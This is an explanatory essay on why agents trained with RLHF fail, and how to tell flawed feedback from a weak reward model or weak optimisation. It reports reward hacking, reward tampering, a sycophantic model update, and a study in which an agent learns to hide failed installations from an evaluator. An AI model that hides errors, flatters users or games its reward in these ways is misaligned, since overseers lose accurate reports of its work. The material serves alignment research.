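# When an agent fails to learn from a reward model: telling a weak reward model from a flawed reward signal

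## How an agent learns from a reward model

Reinforcement learning trains a machine-learning system by reward. The system, called the agent or policy, produces an output, receives a number that rates it, and changes so that highly rated outputs become more likely. Strictly, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible output for a given input, so a language model is already a policy. In a game, the number can come from the score. Writing, advice and most office work have no score, so developers often use people's judgements to train a second system, a reward model, which can give a number to any output. Training an agent this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it shaped most modern chat assistants.

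When a policy fails to learn the intended task, the fault may lie in the feedback, the reward model or the training process, and each needs a different repair. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposes using a reward model to learn what to achieve and a policy to learn how to achieve it, so that developers can examine the two separately. The proposal assumes that for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing it. For example, most readers can pick the better of two summaries, even if they could not have written either.

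### From comparisons to scores

Suppose a developer wants a language model to condense a long report into a paragraph. No formula measures how good the paragraph is. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues developed what became the standard method on a smaller version of this task, summarizing Reddit posts in under 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models process). They started with a model they had trained to imitate human-written summaries. People then read a post with two candidate summaries and chose the better one.

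The team released 64,832 such comparisons. According to OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, about 80 contractors did the work, with written instructions, a shared chat room and regular checks on their judgement. Even with this care, and on a simple task, the labellers agreed with the researchers only 77% of the time on a subset of the comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time.

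To build the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues took the summariser and added a new final layer that outputs a single number in place of the next word. The number gets its meaning from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength, here the score r, and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one item to the other:

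P(people prefer A to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1, the gap is 1 and the formula predicts that people choose A about 73% of the time. A gap of 3 gives 95%, and equal scores give 50%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison, the loss, which training reduces, is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the human choice. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picks A and 1.31 if the labeller picks B. Picking B therefore shifts the model's parameters further, towards a higher score for B.

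Scores of 12 and 11 would predict the same 73% as scores of 2 and 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, states formally that comparisons identify only differences in reward, so they cannot show whether both summaries were good or both were bad. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero by convention at the average score of the human-written summaries. The basic formula also assumes that all labellers share one standard, and Liu and colleagues warn that the fitted scores can be biased when labellers' standards differ.

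### Training the policy

The policy now writes summaries, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the better-scoring ones more probable. Stiennon and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that limits how much the policy can change in each update. OpenAI reports that training used one million summaries, far more than people had compared. Reward models are used because they can score this many summaries, but the risk is that no person has judged most of them.

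For that reason the training objective contains a second term:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here x is the report, y is the summary, π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives the summary, π₀(y|x) is the probability the starting model gave it, and β is a number the developer chooses. Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. The logarithm multiplied by β is called the KL penalty. If a summary scores 2 and has become 20 times as probable as it was at the start, the logarithm is about 3. With β at 0.1, the penalty is about 0.3 and the policy receives a reward of about 1.7.

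Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's outputs varied, so the policy continues to explore, and it keeps them close to the kind of text the reward model was trained on.

Liu and colleagues give the policy that would maximise this objective exactly, in which the probability of each summary is proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). With β at 0.5, one extra point of score multiplies a summary's odds against another summary by about 7. With β at 0.1, the factor is about 22,000. A smaller β therefore makes the policy more sensitive to small differences in score. If the starting model gives a summary zero probability, that probability stays at zero however high the summary's score.

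People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained this way to the human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned by imitation. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) later publicly reproduced the result, and the gains again grew with model size.

### Other sources of reward

Human comparisons are slow and expensive to collect. A developer can instead prompt an existing language model, called a judge, to rate each answer, and use the rating as the reward. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tried this on the same Reddit task in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They prompted the judge to rate each summary from 1 to 10, weighted each possible rating by the probability the judge assigned to it, and rescaled the average to run from −1 to 1. Human evaluators preferred the trained policy's summaries to the starting model's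 74% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained with a reward model fitted to human comparisons. The judge was no larger than the policy. Short summaries of Reddit posts are easy to assess, though, so the result may not carry over to a long technical report.

A prompted judge also avoids a problem that Lee and colleagues call staleness. The usual reward model learns from summaries that the starting policy wrote, and the policy's summaries become less like these as training goes on. A prompted judge isn't trained on those summaries. But when Lee and colleagues used judges to compare pairs of summaries, the order of the two affected the verdict, most of all with smaller judges. To train a model to write research reports, *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) used a judge that marked each report as satisfying, partly satisfying or failing each criterion on a list. The middle verdict often differed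 from experts' assessments, so the developers converted the three verdicts into a two-valued reward.

Some tasks can be scored without judgement. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training in which a checking function replaces the reward model. The function gives a fixed reward if the answer is correct and none otherwise. This works for mathematics problems with known solutions and for instructions such as a word limit. For the report summary, a checker could count the words and look for a required figure, but no answer key lists all the good summaries. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of reward separately, on models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Improvement on open-ended tasks required a reward model, and training with a checker levelled off regardless of the prompts. Gains in mathematics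 and code hardly depended on which was used.

Large developers now combine these sources of reward. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes a system that uses all three and the trade-offs its developers see among them. Rules are precise but cover little. Trained reward models give steadier scores than language models that write out an evaluation, but they are easier to exploit.

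The need for a KL penalty also depends on the source of reward. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 course on training language models, Lambert notes that many recent recipes for reasoning and tool use have dropped the penalty, including GLM-5's reasoning stage. He connects the change to the use of checkers, which are much less prone to exploitation than reward models, so there is less need to keep the policy near its starting point.

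### Reward hacking

The true reward of an answer is the score it deserves by the standard the developer intended. Reward hacking occurs when the policy's score under the reward model rises while its true reward stalls or falls. The policy need not intend this, because the learning algorithm makes high-scoring text more probable whatever the reason for the score.

Stiennon and colleagues produced the effect deliberately. They trained a series of policies against an early reward model, with KL penalties of different strengths, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse, until the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference. In an example OpenAI published, a 28-year-old man asks whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and the over-trained policy's summary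 begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and continues in misspelt fragments to an obscene ending. The reward model was trained on a narrow range of ordinary summaries, and its scores did not reflect the quality of text like this.

Most cases are less obvious. Lambert describes the common form as wordy, confident answers that score well without being more helpful.

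### Why a poor result leaves the cause open

The same project contains a harder case, in which the policies learned to write summaries as long as the limit allowed. OpenAI attributes this to the labellers, who tended to prefer longer summaries. After a correction for length, the preference for the largest policy's summaries over the human-written ones fell from 70% to 65%. But the reward model favoured length more strongly than the labellers did. When Stiennon and colleagues tested it on summaries that people had both improved and shortened, human evaluators chose the improved version 76.4% of the time, while the reward model gave it the higher score only 62.6% of the time. If the developer wanted brevity, a better reward model would have removed only some of the excess length, because the labellers also favoured longer summaries. Nobody could tell from the length of the summaries how much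 of the excess came from the labellers' preference and how much from the reward model's error.

In an earlier OpenAI project, the flaw was in the feedback. Labellers gave high ratings to summaries that the researchers considered mediocre, so the policy learned to write mediocre summaries. A larger reward model would not have fixed this, because it would only have predicted the same ratings more accurately.

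Training can also break while the reward stays the same, and a developer who sees only the damaged policy might well blame the reward. GLM-5 uses a routine to select the parts of the text that the model attends to. Its developers found that some versions of this routine could return different selections for the same input, and that performance collapsed after a few training steps with those versions. Using a version that always returned the same selection fixed the problem. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* lists more than 20 details of this sort for the summarisation recipe alone.

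The record of a training run narrows the possible causes of failure a little. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training with checkers, lists what to check first for each symptom. If the reward stays at zero, Verma looks first at the code that extracts the answer and at whether repeated attempts ever earn different rewards. If the reward is above zero but the share of solved problems stays flat, Verma first asks whether the model can do the task at all. A rising reward is the least informative record, because success and reward hacking both produce it. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model that endorsed almost anything users told it, and withdrew it three days later. Lambert points out in *Lecture 9* that the training run had looked healthy on the company's metrics.

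This matters more when the supervisor is weaker than the agent, as when a person or a small model must score a report whose claims they cannot check. A bad result may then go unnoticed, and its cause is harder to trace. If the supervisor's judgements contain the information needed to tell good work from bad, a more capable reward model may be able to recover it. If they do not, a more capable reward model will only copy the supervisor's mistakes more exactly.

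## Three kinds of failure and how to define them

The three causes are clearest when defined by the change that would remove each one. Take the agent that condenses long reports. Its developer wants summaries without factual errors. An office worker supervises the agent, checking each summary against the main text of the report and then approving or rejecting it. After training, many of the summaries still contain errors.

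No reward model, however capable, could repair a signal failure from the same feedback and inputs. The supervisor never opens the appendix, so she is as likely to approve a summary that misquotes an appendix table as one that quotes it correctly. A reward model that predicted her verdicts perfectly would reward both equally. The developer needs different feedback, for example from an accountant who reads the appendix.

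A reward-model failure is one that a larger or better trained reward model would fix, given the same source of feedback and the same inputs. For example, the supervisor rejects summaries that misstate a date from the main text, but the reward model may be too small to match dates across a long document, or may have been trained on too few rejected summaries to learn what was wrong with them. More labels from the same supervisor count as better training because the source of feedback is the same.

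An optimisation failure is one that remains even when the policy trains on the true reward. For example, the accountant might score every summary correctly and the agent might still make mistakes, perhaps because it so rarely writes an accurate summary that training has little to reinforce. The term also covers failures that occur because the agent is too small for the task. One agent can have all three kinds of failure at once, so a diagnosis has to estimate how many errors each one causes.

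### The same division in statistics

Statisticians split a trained model's error in a similar way. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, give the standard formula. Let L be a model's average loss on all the cases it will meet, so that lower is better:

L(trained) − L(best) = [L(trained) − L(fit)] + [L(fit) − L(class)] + [L(class) − L(best)]

Here "best" is the best model of any kind, "class" is the best model the chosen architecture can represent, "fit" is the model of that architecture that best fits the training data, and "trained" is the model that training produces. From left to right, the brackets are the optimisation error (training stopped short of the best fit), the estimation error (the data were limited) and the approximation error (the architecture was too small). Older theory covered only the trade-off between approximation and estimation errors. *The Tradeoffs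 of Large Scale Learning* (Bottou and Bousquet, 2007) added the effect of approximate optimisation.

All these terms measure distance from the best score on the stated objective. If that objective differs from what the developer wants, there is also a specification error, which Maier and colleagues treat separately. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) points out that specification error can persist even with no estimation or optimisation error. It compares two driving systems trained to imitate people. One predicts human steering slightly better on wide roads, and the other responds more safely to rare hazards. Because the hazards are so rare, the average imitation loss can favour the more dangerous system.

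Training on a learned reward involves two learning problems, one for the reward model and one for the policy, so each statistical term appears twice.

| Statistical term | In the reward model | In the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Specification error | Signal failure: the feedback departs from the true reward | Any error in the reward model, whatever its source |
| Approximation error | Reward-model failure: the model is too small | Optimisation failure: the agent is too small |
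| Estimation error | Reward-model failure: too few labels | Optimisation failure: too few practice tasks |
| Optimisation error | Reward-model failure: a poor fit to the labels | Optimisation failure: poor exploration or settings |

"Optimisation failure" is therefore wider than the statistician's "optimisation error".

The border between specification and estimation is less sharp than the table suggests. Maier and colleagues note that estimation error can be a second source of misspecification, because a finite set of examples determines the objective for only some cases. Suppose none of the labelled reports had an appendix. The labels would contain nothing about appendices, as in a signal failure, but more labels might solve the problem. If the supervisor would catch the errors in reports that have an appendix, the failure belongs to the reward model.

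Researchers have not settled on one way to divide up the error in RLHF. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) splits it into error from sampling, from a shift in the reward, and from clipping of the KL penalty. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) splits it into concentration, optimisation and generalisation. Neither separates flawed feedback from a weak reward model, which developers need to do when deciding whether to pay for better labels or for a larger model. A short survey, *Failure Modes of Learning Reward Models for LLMs and other Sequence Models*, comes closer, with separate categories for ambiguous preferences and for reward models that generalise badly.

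### Three meanings of "fundamental"

People who call a failure of RLHF fundamental may mean that the feedback lacks the necessary information, that no version of the method could succeed, or that the data would cost too much. These claims have different consequences.

Missing information is the case that matches signal failure. The form of the feedback alone can cause it. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) gives an example. An evaluator always values action A at 1. She values action B at 10 when she notices its merit, which happens 40% of the time, and at 0 otherwise. In comparisons she chooses A 60% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry reward model gives A the higher score, and more comparisons would not change that. If she gave ratings instead, B would average 4 and A would average 1. People calibrate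 ratings poorly, but here ratings preserve the strength of her preferences, which comparisons lose.

Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, derives a lower limit on error from the amount of information that feedback can carry. Suppose the supervisor's intention is one of M equally likely possibilities, and a piece of feedback carries at most C bits of information about it. If any wrong guess counts as a complete failure, then

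error rate ≥ 1 − (C + 1) / log₂ M

With 1,024 possible intentions and 3 bits of feedback, every learner, whatever its size, guesses wrong at least 60% of the time. Cao concludes that adding labels alone cannot bring the error rate below this limit. This conclusion assumes that the learner gets one piece of feedback about each intention. Several labels about the same intention, with independent errors, could together carry more than 3 bits.

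Casper and colleagues call a problem tractable if better methodology could address it within RLHF, and fundamental if overcoming it would require a method that is no longer RLHF. They describe the distinction as soft, and it doesn't follow the boundaries between the three failures. They class evaluators' limited view of a situation as tractable, because developers can show evaluators everything the policy observes. Until developers do so, the limited view causes a signal failure, though one that can be easy to repair. They class poor generalisation from correctly labelled data as fundamental, because no finite sample can represent an unlimited range of answers. By the definitions above, this is a reward-model failure, which better sampling can reduce but may never remove completely.

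Leike and colleagues observe that with unlimited data from the right distribution and enough capacity, a reward model could learn the correct reward even as a lookup table. They leave open whether it can be accurate enough on a realistic budget.

Gaikwad (2025), in *Murphy's Laws of AI Alignment*, a working paper, calculates how the cost grows in a simple case. A developer must decide between two standards that differ only in a fraction α of cases. In those cases labellers choose the better answer with probability ½ + ε, and elsewhere their labels are coin flips. Even with a tool that recognises the informative cases, the developer may have to go through

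(1 / (2αε²)) · ln(γ/η)

cases, where γ is the loss from adopting the wrong standard and η is the expected loss the developer will accept. If 1% of cases are informative, labellers are right 55% of the time in them, and the developer wants to cut the expected loss to a tenth of γ, the formula gives about 46,000 cases, of which about 460 are informative. If labellers are right only 51% of the time, it gives about 1.15 million. If they lean towards the worse answer, further labels only make the wrong conclusion more certain, and the problem is no longer one of cost.

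Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025) give a much larger estimate in *Position*. They write that developers collect 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons, but that representing the world's population would take 10 million to 100 million. The lower range is too low even for early projects, since the Reddit summarisation project released 64,832 comparisons. The upper range is for representing the values of all humanity, which is much harder than producing an accurate summary.

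### Reward gaming and the reward-result gap

In 2018, Leike and colleagues similarly distinguished failures that a better reward model would fix from those it would not. They hold that a better reward model could in principle solve "reward gaming", their term for reward hacking that exploits errors in the reward function itself.

Leike and colleagues start from the fact that a suitable reward function exists whenever acceptable behaviour does. If a function rewards the agent only while its history belongs to the set of all acceptable histories, acceptable behaviour is the best strategy. In practice, a reward model must also have the capacity to represent such a function and learn it from a reasonable amount of data. Leike and colleagues assume that enough capacity and the right training algorithms can extract the user's intentions from data. If the supervisor's verdicts do not reflect her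 intentions, as with the appendix, that assumption fails and a better reward model does not help. They also say that possibly the greatest weakness of reward modelling is that nobody knows whether it works in practice.

A more accurate reward model would not stop reward tampering, because the agent bypasses the model by changing the stored reward or the code that computes it. Developers have to secure the software and hardware instead.

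The "reward-result gap" covers failures that remain even when the reward is correct. Leike and colleagues define it by imagining an observer who watches the agent and uses a perfect method to infer which reward function it seems to be maximising. The gap is the difference between that function and the reward model. It can arise because rewards are too rare or of the wrong size, training settings are bad, or the agent explores too little. Even an agent that reasons perfectly from its evidence may never discover the best strategy if it does not explore.

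The reward-result gap and optimisation failure coincide when the reward model is correct, but they can differ when it is wrong. An agent that fails to learn a bad reward shows a reward-result gap, but the users may be better off because it failed.

Leike and colleagues add that developers may need to fit the reward to the agent's weaknesses, for example by steering it away from unsafe states. This complicates using the true reward as a benchmark, because training on it does not always give the highest success an agent can reach. If the accountant gives 1 for a faultless summary and 0 for anything else, a weak agent may almost never earn a reward. The agent could learn more from a reward model that gives partial credit, even though that model's scores follow the accountant's standard less closely.

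### A worked example

Suppose the developer trains the agent four times from the same starting point, on the same reports and for the same number of steps, changing only the reward. The accountant then checks each trained agent's summaries of new reports. The figures are invented.

| Reward during training | Summaries without errors | Gain | Likely cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current reward model | 50% | | |
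| Much larger reward model, same labels | 53% | 3 points | Reward-model failure |
| Supervisor's own verdict on every summary | 55% | 2 points | Reward-model failure that the larger model did not remove |
| Accountant's verdict (true reward) | 80% | 25 points | Mostly signal failure |

The last agent still fails on 20% of reports, which is optimisation failure. Of the 50 percentage points between the current agent and perfect success, about 5 are due to the weak reward model, up to 25 to the flawed signal and 20 to optimisation failure. A developer who had made only the first two runs might have switched to an even larger reward model, when better labels would have helped far more.

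The 3-point gain may not be real. With 200 test reports per agent, the standard error of the difference between two success rates near 50% is about 5 points, and reducing it to 1 point takes about 5,000 reports per agent. Training runs also vary by chance. Casper and colleagues describe reinforcement learning with neural networks as unstable and often highly sensitive to its starting conditions, so the developer should repeat each run.

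The next 2 points could come from several weaknesses. The larger reward model may still be too small, or the supervisor may have labelled too few summaries. Coverage may also be poor, because the reward model learned from old summaries while the supervisor judged the ones the agent was writing.

Part of the 25 points may come from careless slips by the supervisor. Suppose she approves 70% of accurate summaries and 40% of faulty ones. She still approves accurate summaries more often, so random slips slow the training without changing its goal. A reward model that averages over many verdicts could then train the agent faster than the verdicts themselves, and might reach more than 55% in the same number of steps. If she approves accurate and faulty summaries equally often, as she does when the error concerns the appendix, averaging cannot help. The developer can tell random slips from this blindness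 to the appendix by asking her to judge some summaries again, because only the slips will vary from one occasion to the next.

The four runs do not explain the remaining 20 points. A larger agent, longer training and a reward with partial credit would each test a different explanation. Some reports may also be so unclear that no summary would satisfy the accountant. The table does not include the agent's success rate before training. If that rate was already 49%, the agent learned almost nothing from the current reward model.

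### Nobody observes a perfect reward model

The definition of signal failure covers every possible reward model, but a developer can train only a few. Even if a model ten times larger raises success only from 50% to 53%, one a thousand times larger might reach 70%. Results that level off over several sizes make a signal failure more likely but don't prove it. Developers usually don't have the true reward either. Liu and colleagues treat it as unobserved, so developers can only estimate it from people's choices.

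Sometimes we can prove that the reward signal is flawed without having a perfect reward model. If two answers deserve different rewards, but the feedback and the inputs are identical for both, no reward model can tell them apart. Casper and colleagues cite a robotic hand that learned to move between the viewer and an object instead of reaching for it, because evaluators who saw only flat images could not tell the difference. A reward model limited to the same images and verdicts would have had no information it could use to correct the verdicts.

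Developers usually assess a reward model by training a policy on it and asking people to rate the results. Casper and colleagues warn that human approval is then both the training signal and the test, so the same errors can affect both and go unnoticed. Evidence about the signal has to come from another source, such as the accountant.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose another source. The developer writes many separate requirements, each with its own test cases and pass mark, then trains the agent on some and tests it on the rest. If the agent meets the training requirements but fails the others, the training objective left something out. Their simplest procedure needs 3,506 newly sampled requirements to estimate the gap between the two groups to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, with each violation scored from 0 to 1. But the result covers only the kinds of requirement that somebody thought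 to include.

### A larger model brings outside knowledge

Since developers build reward models out of language models, a larger one may also bring knowledge that the labels never contained.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence. It describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data but built on different language models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The two models scored one-word answers to the question of what is the greatest thing ever. The Gemma version scored variants of "Love" highest, and the Llama version scored variants of "Freedom" highest. The researchers then trained their own pairs of reward models with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the difference in values narrowed early in training and then stopped shrinking. Mitigating the difference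 took about 100,000 comparisons, and even then reward models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both. The researchers tested single words and trained no agents, so their results don't show whether the inherited knowledge makes a reward model better or worse at a task.

Before training on any labels, the larger reward model in the worked example may have learned that a misquoted table is an error, and it may still penalise one slightly even though the supervisor does not. Some of the 3 points would then come from a better signal. The definitions therefore need to require that the labels set the standard and that outside knowledge only help the reward model apply it. Otherwise, a reward model that had already learned the accountant's standard could apply it without using the labels, and no failure would ever count as a signal failure.

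A developer can check this by having the larger model score summaries before training it on any labels. If it already gives lower scores to summaries that misquote tables, the gain on those summaries came from its earlier training.

### The gaps need not add up

The gaps in the worked example add up to 50 points because each is the difference between one row and the next. The terms in the statistical formula add up for the same reason, so the sum does not show that the causes are independent. As *Modern Methods in Associative Memory* (2025) recounts, Bottou and Bousquet argued that when computing power is limited, a rough fit to all the data can beat a precise fit to part of it. A developer may therefore accept more optimisation error to reduce estimation error.

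A reward model's mistakes can also do more harm when the agent optimises harder, because, as Liu and colleagues explain, the policy can concentrate on the answers that the model scores too highly. Suppose one summary in a hundred is bad but receives the top score. A summary picked at random has a 1% chance of being one of these, but if the agent writes 100 summaries and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance rises to about 63%.

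A fifth run would show whether the signal and the reward model interact in the worked example. The developer would train the current, smaller reward model on the accountant's labels and use it as the reward. If the agent reached 75%, better labels would add 25 points whether the reward came from a reward model or from direct verdicts, and the gaps would add up. If it reached 58%, better labels alone would add 8 points and the supervisor's direct verdicts alone would add 5, while the accountant's direct verdicts, which combine both improvements, add 30. The other 17 points would require both improvements together, so the share the developer assigned to each cause would depend on which change came first.

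## When the feedback cannot teach the task

Several arguments conclude that the usual feedback makes signal failure unavoidable on some tasks. They share three premises: the reward model learns what the developer wants only from the feedback, two different true rewards would have produced the same feedback, and those two rewards require different behaviour. If all three hold, any reward the model learns will be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Most replies deny either the first premise, by adding knowledge that the labels did not supply, or the third, by showing that the same behaviour is best under both rewards.

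### Random and systematic errors

More labels remove some errors but not others. Suppose the supervisor compares many pairs of summaries, where one is accurate and the other misquotes a table. In the first case, she makes random slips but picks the accurate summary 60% of the time. In the second, the inaccurate summaries read more smoothly, and she picks the accurate one only 40% of the time. The table below gives the chance that the majority of her verdicts favours the accurate summaries.

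| Number of verdicts | She picks the accurate summary 60% of the time | She picks it 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

Ratings behave in the same way. If every rating contains a fixed bias b and a random error with standard deviation σ, the average of n ratings has an expected squared error of

b² + σ²/n

With b = 1 and σ = 2, the error falls from 5 with one rating to 1.04 with a hundred and 1.0004 with ten thousand, because only the second term shrinks as the number of ratings grows.

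Random error can even carry information. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what a reward model could learn from unlimited data of various kinds. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, people make fewer mistakes as the difference in reward between two answers grows, so how often they choose each answer reveals the size of that difference, whereas choices made without any mistakes would reveal only which answer is better.

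Knowing the correct order of outputs is not always enough to choose the best action. Suppose the agent can write a safe summary or attempt an ambitious one, which turns out excellent half the time and useless half the time. Error-free comparisons rank excellent above safe and safe above useless. Scores of 10, 6 and 0 fit that ranking, and so do scores of 10, 2 and 0. The ambitious attempt averages 5 in both cases, so the agent should write the safe summary if it scores 6 and attempt the ambitious one if the safe summary scores 2.

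Skalse and colleagues stress that this benefit depends on the mistakes following the assumed formula. If a fifth of the labeller's clicks are random, a true gap of 3 produces 86% agreement instead of 95%, and the reward model learns a gap of about 1.8. A true gap of 1 shrinks to about 0.8. The order stays the same, but the larger gap is now 2.4 times the smaller one instead of 3 times, and more labels won't correct this unless the reward model accounts for the random clicks.

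### What the evaluator does not see

An evaluator who reasons sensibly can still make systematic errors if she sees only part of what the agent did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalize this in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, and forms a belief about what happened. She then chooses between observations according to the true reward she expects under that belief, with Bradley-Terry noise. The reward model is trained as if she had seen everything. Lang and colleagues prove that if a given course of events always produces the same observation, then even with unlimited comparisons the reward model learns how good the agent's work looks to her rather than how good it is, and the best policy under that reward is the one that looks best to her.

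The main example is an agent that installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, a package that depends on them. It can run this second installation normally or with an option that discards error messages. A failed attempt is worse than no attempt, and a hidden failure is slightly worse still. If the log shows only the driver installation, the agent either never tried to install CUDA or hid a failed attempt. Suppose the evaluator considers the two equally likely.

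| What happened | True reward | What the log contains | Evaluator's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers only | 1 | Drivers installed | −2 |
| Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | Both installed | 11 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | Drivers installed, error | −4 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | Drivers installed | −2 |

The score of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If the CUDA installation succeeds half the time, an agent that logs its errors earns a true reward of 3.5 on average, and the evaluator's scores also average 3.5. An agent that hides them earns a true reward of 3, but its scores average 4.5. Training on these scores therefore favours hiding errors, and training on a reward model that predicted them perfectly would favour it just as strongly.

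If p is the probability she gives to a hidden failure, the silent log scores 1 − 6p. An honest error message scores −4, which is higher only if p is above 5/6, or about 83%.

An evaluator can also be too suspicious. Suppose the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, so the agent should stop after the drivers and collect 1. An evaluator who is 90% sure that silence hides a failure scores the silent log at −4.4. An open attempt averages −2.5, so the agent makes the attempt, even though stopping is better. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, because the agent gives up true reward to avoid being underestimated. They call the earlier failure deceptive inflation, because the evaluator overestimates the work by more than she would have under the best policy. They prove that when the learned reward and the true reward disagree about which policies are best, the policy that training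 favours must show at least one of these failures. In simulations with a synthetic evaluator, the agent switched between hiding errors and logging them exactly where the theory predicted. Researchers disagree about whether real human feedback teaches language models to mislead.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that the evaluator does not know the agent's habits. If she knew exactly how often the agent hid failures and reasoned perfectly from that, her scores would be right on average and the gap would close. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, and it would be hardest during training, when the agent's habits keep changing.

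### Modelling the evaluator's beliefs

A developer who cannot show the evaluator more may still be able to interpret her verdicts better. The evaluator gave the silent log −2 because she was averaging over two possibilities, a successful driver installation and a hidden failure. Suppose the developer knows she considered them equally likely. The other logs show that she values installing the drivers at 1, so she must value a hidden failure at −5 for the average to be −2. The developer can therefore work out this value even though the evaluator never saw a hidden failure.

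The same example shows where this approach fails. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent switched off error messages, so the evaluator's score of 11 determines only the average value of the two kinds of success. If she thinks they are equally likely, her scores fit true rewards of 11 for both, but they also fit 2 for a success with error messages on and 20 for a success with them off. The agent should switch error messages off if the second pair is correct, even though the developer has modelled the evaluator's beliefs correctly.

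Lang and colleagues tested training that takes the evaluator's beliefs into account in four small simulations where ordinary training had missed the best policy. It found the best policy in three. In the other, shown in the table above, the agent still hid its errors. In one of the three successes, the feedback had also left the reward ambiguous, and they attributed that result to luck. They also constructed a case in which a reward that fits the feedback leads to a worse policy than ordinary training would. Where no ambiguity remains, though, small errors in the assumed beliefs produce only small errors in the inferred reward.

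People do not form probabilities over every possible course of events, so a belief model of this kind would be hard to write down. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a simpler version in which the evaluator thinks in features. For a piece of code, these might be validity, simplicity, syntax errors and security vulnerabilities. Her score is the sum of the features she believes are present, each weighted by how much she likes or dislikes it.

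In the paper's example, an evaluator reads several pieces of code and doesn't notice that one contains a vulnerability. Her scores therefore contain no information about vulnerabilities, and a reward that favors them fits her feedback perfectly. The developer can change this by adding one piece of code in which she does notice a vulnerability. Suppose, using invented numbers, that she gives 3 to valid code that looks clean and −5 to similar code with a vulnerability she can see. A vulnerability must therefore lower the score by 8 points. If the code that looked clean also contained one, its score should be −5, and the developer can correct it without asking her again.

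This correction requires the developer to know what the evaluator believed about each piece of code, and the reward model to recognise the features that are really there, including those the evaluator missed. The evaluator must also notice each kind of flaw at least sometimes. More exactly, Lang and Forré show that the feedback is sufficient if the true features of every possible output can be written as a weighted sum of the feature lists she has believed in. They report no experiments. The hardest part is imitating her beliefs, and for this they suggest prompting a language model to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of the model. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, object that belief models need beliefs specified by hand and do not transfer to open-ended tasks. They instead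 train a monitor to check the agent's full record.

Whether a failure lies in the reward model or the signal depends on whether a better interpretation of the same feedback could correct it. If a few reports print a table in the main text, the supervisor who never opens the appendix will reject summaries that misquote it. A reward model that recognises misquotes anywhere, and allows for her not reading appendices, could use those verdicts to penalise appendix errors too, so the failure would be in the reward model. If she has never caught a misquote of any kind, her verdicts give the reward model no basis for penalising misquotes, and the failure is in the signal.

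### Several rewards behind the same behaviour

Feedback can be ambiguous about the reward even when the evaluator sees everything. This problem first became prominent in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's reward from their behaviour instead of from comparisons. Ng and Russell characterised it in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Any observed behaviour is the best possible behaviour under a large set of rewards, which always includes a reward of zero everywhere because that makes all behaviour equally good. As a rule of thumb, they preferred the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

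Much of this ambiguity is harmless because the same behaviour is best under all the rewards in question. Adding 10 to the score of every summary changes nothing. Multiplying every score by 2 does not change which policy is best under the scores alone, although with a KL penalty it has the same effect as halving β. Some rewards for progress are also harmless. In *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell assign each stage of a task a number, called its potential, and add the difference in potential to the agent's reward whenever it moves from one stage to another. If a finished draft has a potential of 5 and every other stage has zero, the agent gains 5 points when it completes the draft and loses them when it submits the summary or throws the draft away. If later rewards are not discounted, these gains and losses cancel out over every completed task. Ng,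 Harada and Russell also prove that, without knowing more about the environment, a developer cannot be sure that any other kind of change will preserve the best policy.

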